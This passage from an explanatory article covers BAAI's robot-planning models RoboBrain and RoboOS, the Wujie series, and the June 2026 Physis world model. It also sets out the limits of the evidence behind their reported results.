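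Tan and colleagues tested the planning in three settings: a restaurant, a household and a supermarket. A special 7-billion-parameter version of RoboBrain averaged 81.7 per cent, compared with 76.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, and 53.6 per cent for the Qwen model that RoboBrain had started from. But DeepSeek-V3 had written the 45,000 training examples for this skill, which covered the same three settings. The result shows that a small model can learn a narrow job from a large one and do it slightly better, which is useful because the small one needs far less computing power. It is little evidence of how either would plan in a hospital or a factory.

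A robot with a good plan may also fail to carry it out, which the planning scores don't measure. If it completes each step 95 per cent of the time, it will complete a ten-step task only about 60 per cent of the time.

Tan and colleagues ran RoboOS on physical single-arm, two-armed, humanoid and wheeled robots in a restaurant, a household and a supermarket. *RoboOS-NeXT* followed in October 2025 with a more detailed shared memory and a design meant to keep a group of robots working when something goes wrong, and was demonstrated in the same settings. These trials are good evidence that the software can coordinate very different machines, but weaker evidence that a business could rely on it, because the developers chose the tasks.

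### The Wujie series and the next physical state

At its June 2025 conference, BAAI dropped the Wudao name for its new models and introduced the Wujie series (悟界, also written WuJie). 雷峰网's *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026) describes the renaming as part of a move towards the physical world and the life sciences. According to *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*, the first Wujie models were a multimodal world model, a model for brain science and a planner for robots. BAAI now also uses the name for Emu3.5.

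In June 2026 BAAI introduced two models that depart from the thinking behind Emu3: Physis-v0.1, which it called the world's first general-purpose foundation model of the physical world, and RoboBrain Orca, a robot planner based on the same principle. Wang said the main driver of progress was now predicting the next physical state, rather than just the next token.

Wang told 界面新闻 that language models learn a description of the world, video generators learn what it looks like, and 3D models learn its shape, but none of this is the same as knowing how things behave. In one of his examples, a video generator can produce a convincing flying pig, and a robot relying on such a model might infer that it could fly too. He also gave the example of a bottle about to fall off a table, where the right response depends on whether the cap is on.

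Physis therefore predicts changes in a compressed description of the physical situation, rather than pixels or frames. An encoder produces this description from video, depth measurements, 3D scans and touch-sensor readings. 证券时报's *从“预测下一个词”到“预测下一个物理状态”* (2026) reported that Physis could reason about more than 50 kinds of complex physical scene. The approach is closest to JEPA, a family of models associated with Yann LeCun, who had argued at BAAI's 2023 conference that language models alone would not lead to artificial general intelligence. Wang said BAAI wanted to combine that approach with a language model, which he considered essential for reasoning and decisions.

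This is a considerable change from 2024, when the title of the Emu3 paper claimed that next-token prediction "is all you need". Wang called the change a natural progression and said BAAI could not have gone straight to world models without first learning how multimodal models improve with scale. Another reason, he said, was that BAAI had found its robot models could not cope with unfamiliar situations. He said models that turn pictures and instructions directly into actions were useful for jobs such as sorting parcels, but were slow and generalised poorly.

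It is too early to say whether Physis does better. The launch reports give no parameter count, training data or benchmark scores for it. According to them, Orca can support long periods of independent work in warehouses and hotels, but they do not give its success rate. The claim to be first is also hard to assess. Wang said in the same month that direct comparison was impossible because researchers had not agreed on what a general world model is.

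The other June 2026 releases were more specialised. Brainμ 1.0 converts brain signals from people, macaques and mice into tokens and links them to language and pictures. It is meant to help screen for diseases such as Alzheimer's. OpenComplex2.5 covers four steps in drug discovery, including predicting a protein's structure and how strongly a drug will bind to it. BAAI also updated FlagOS, which by then supported 32 chips from 18 makers.

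Wang compared world models in 2026 to deep learning in about 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, and expected the equivalent breakthrough in three to five years. He said the world-model team was not especially large but had enough resources for the research stage. It combined researchers from the earlier multimodal and robot projects with a new group that BAAI had set up at the start of the year. One of its leaders, Chen Boyuan, was 22. Wang thought Chinese and foreign researchers were starting from almost the same point, and accepted that BAAI might have chosen the wrong approach. The team mainly lacked data on physical actions, which BAAI was collecting with partners and in real workplaces.
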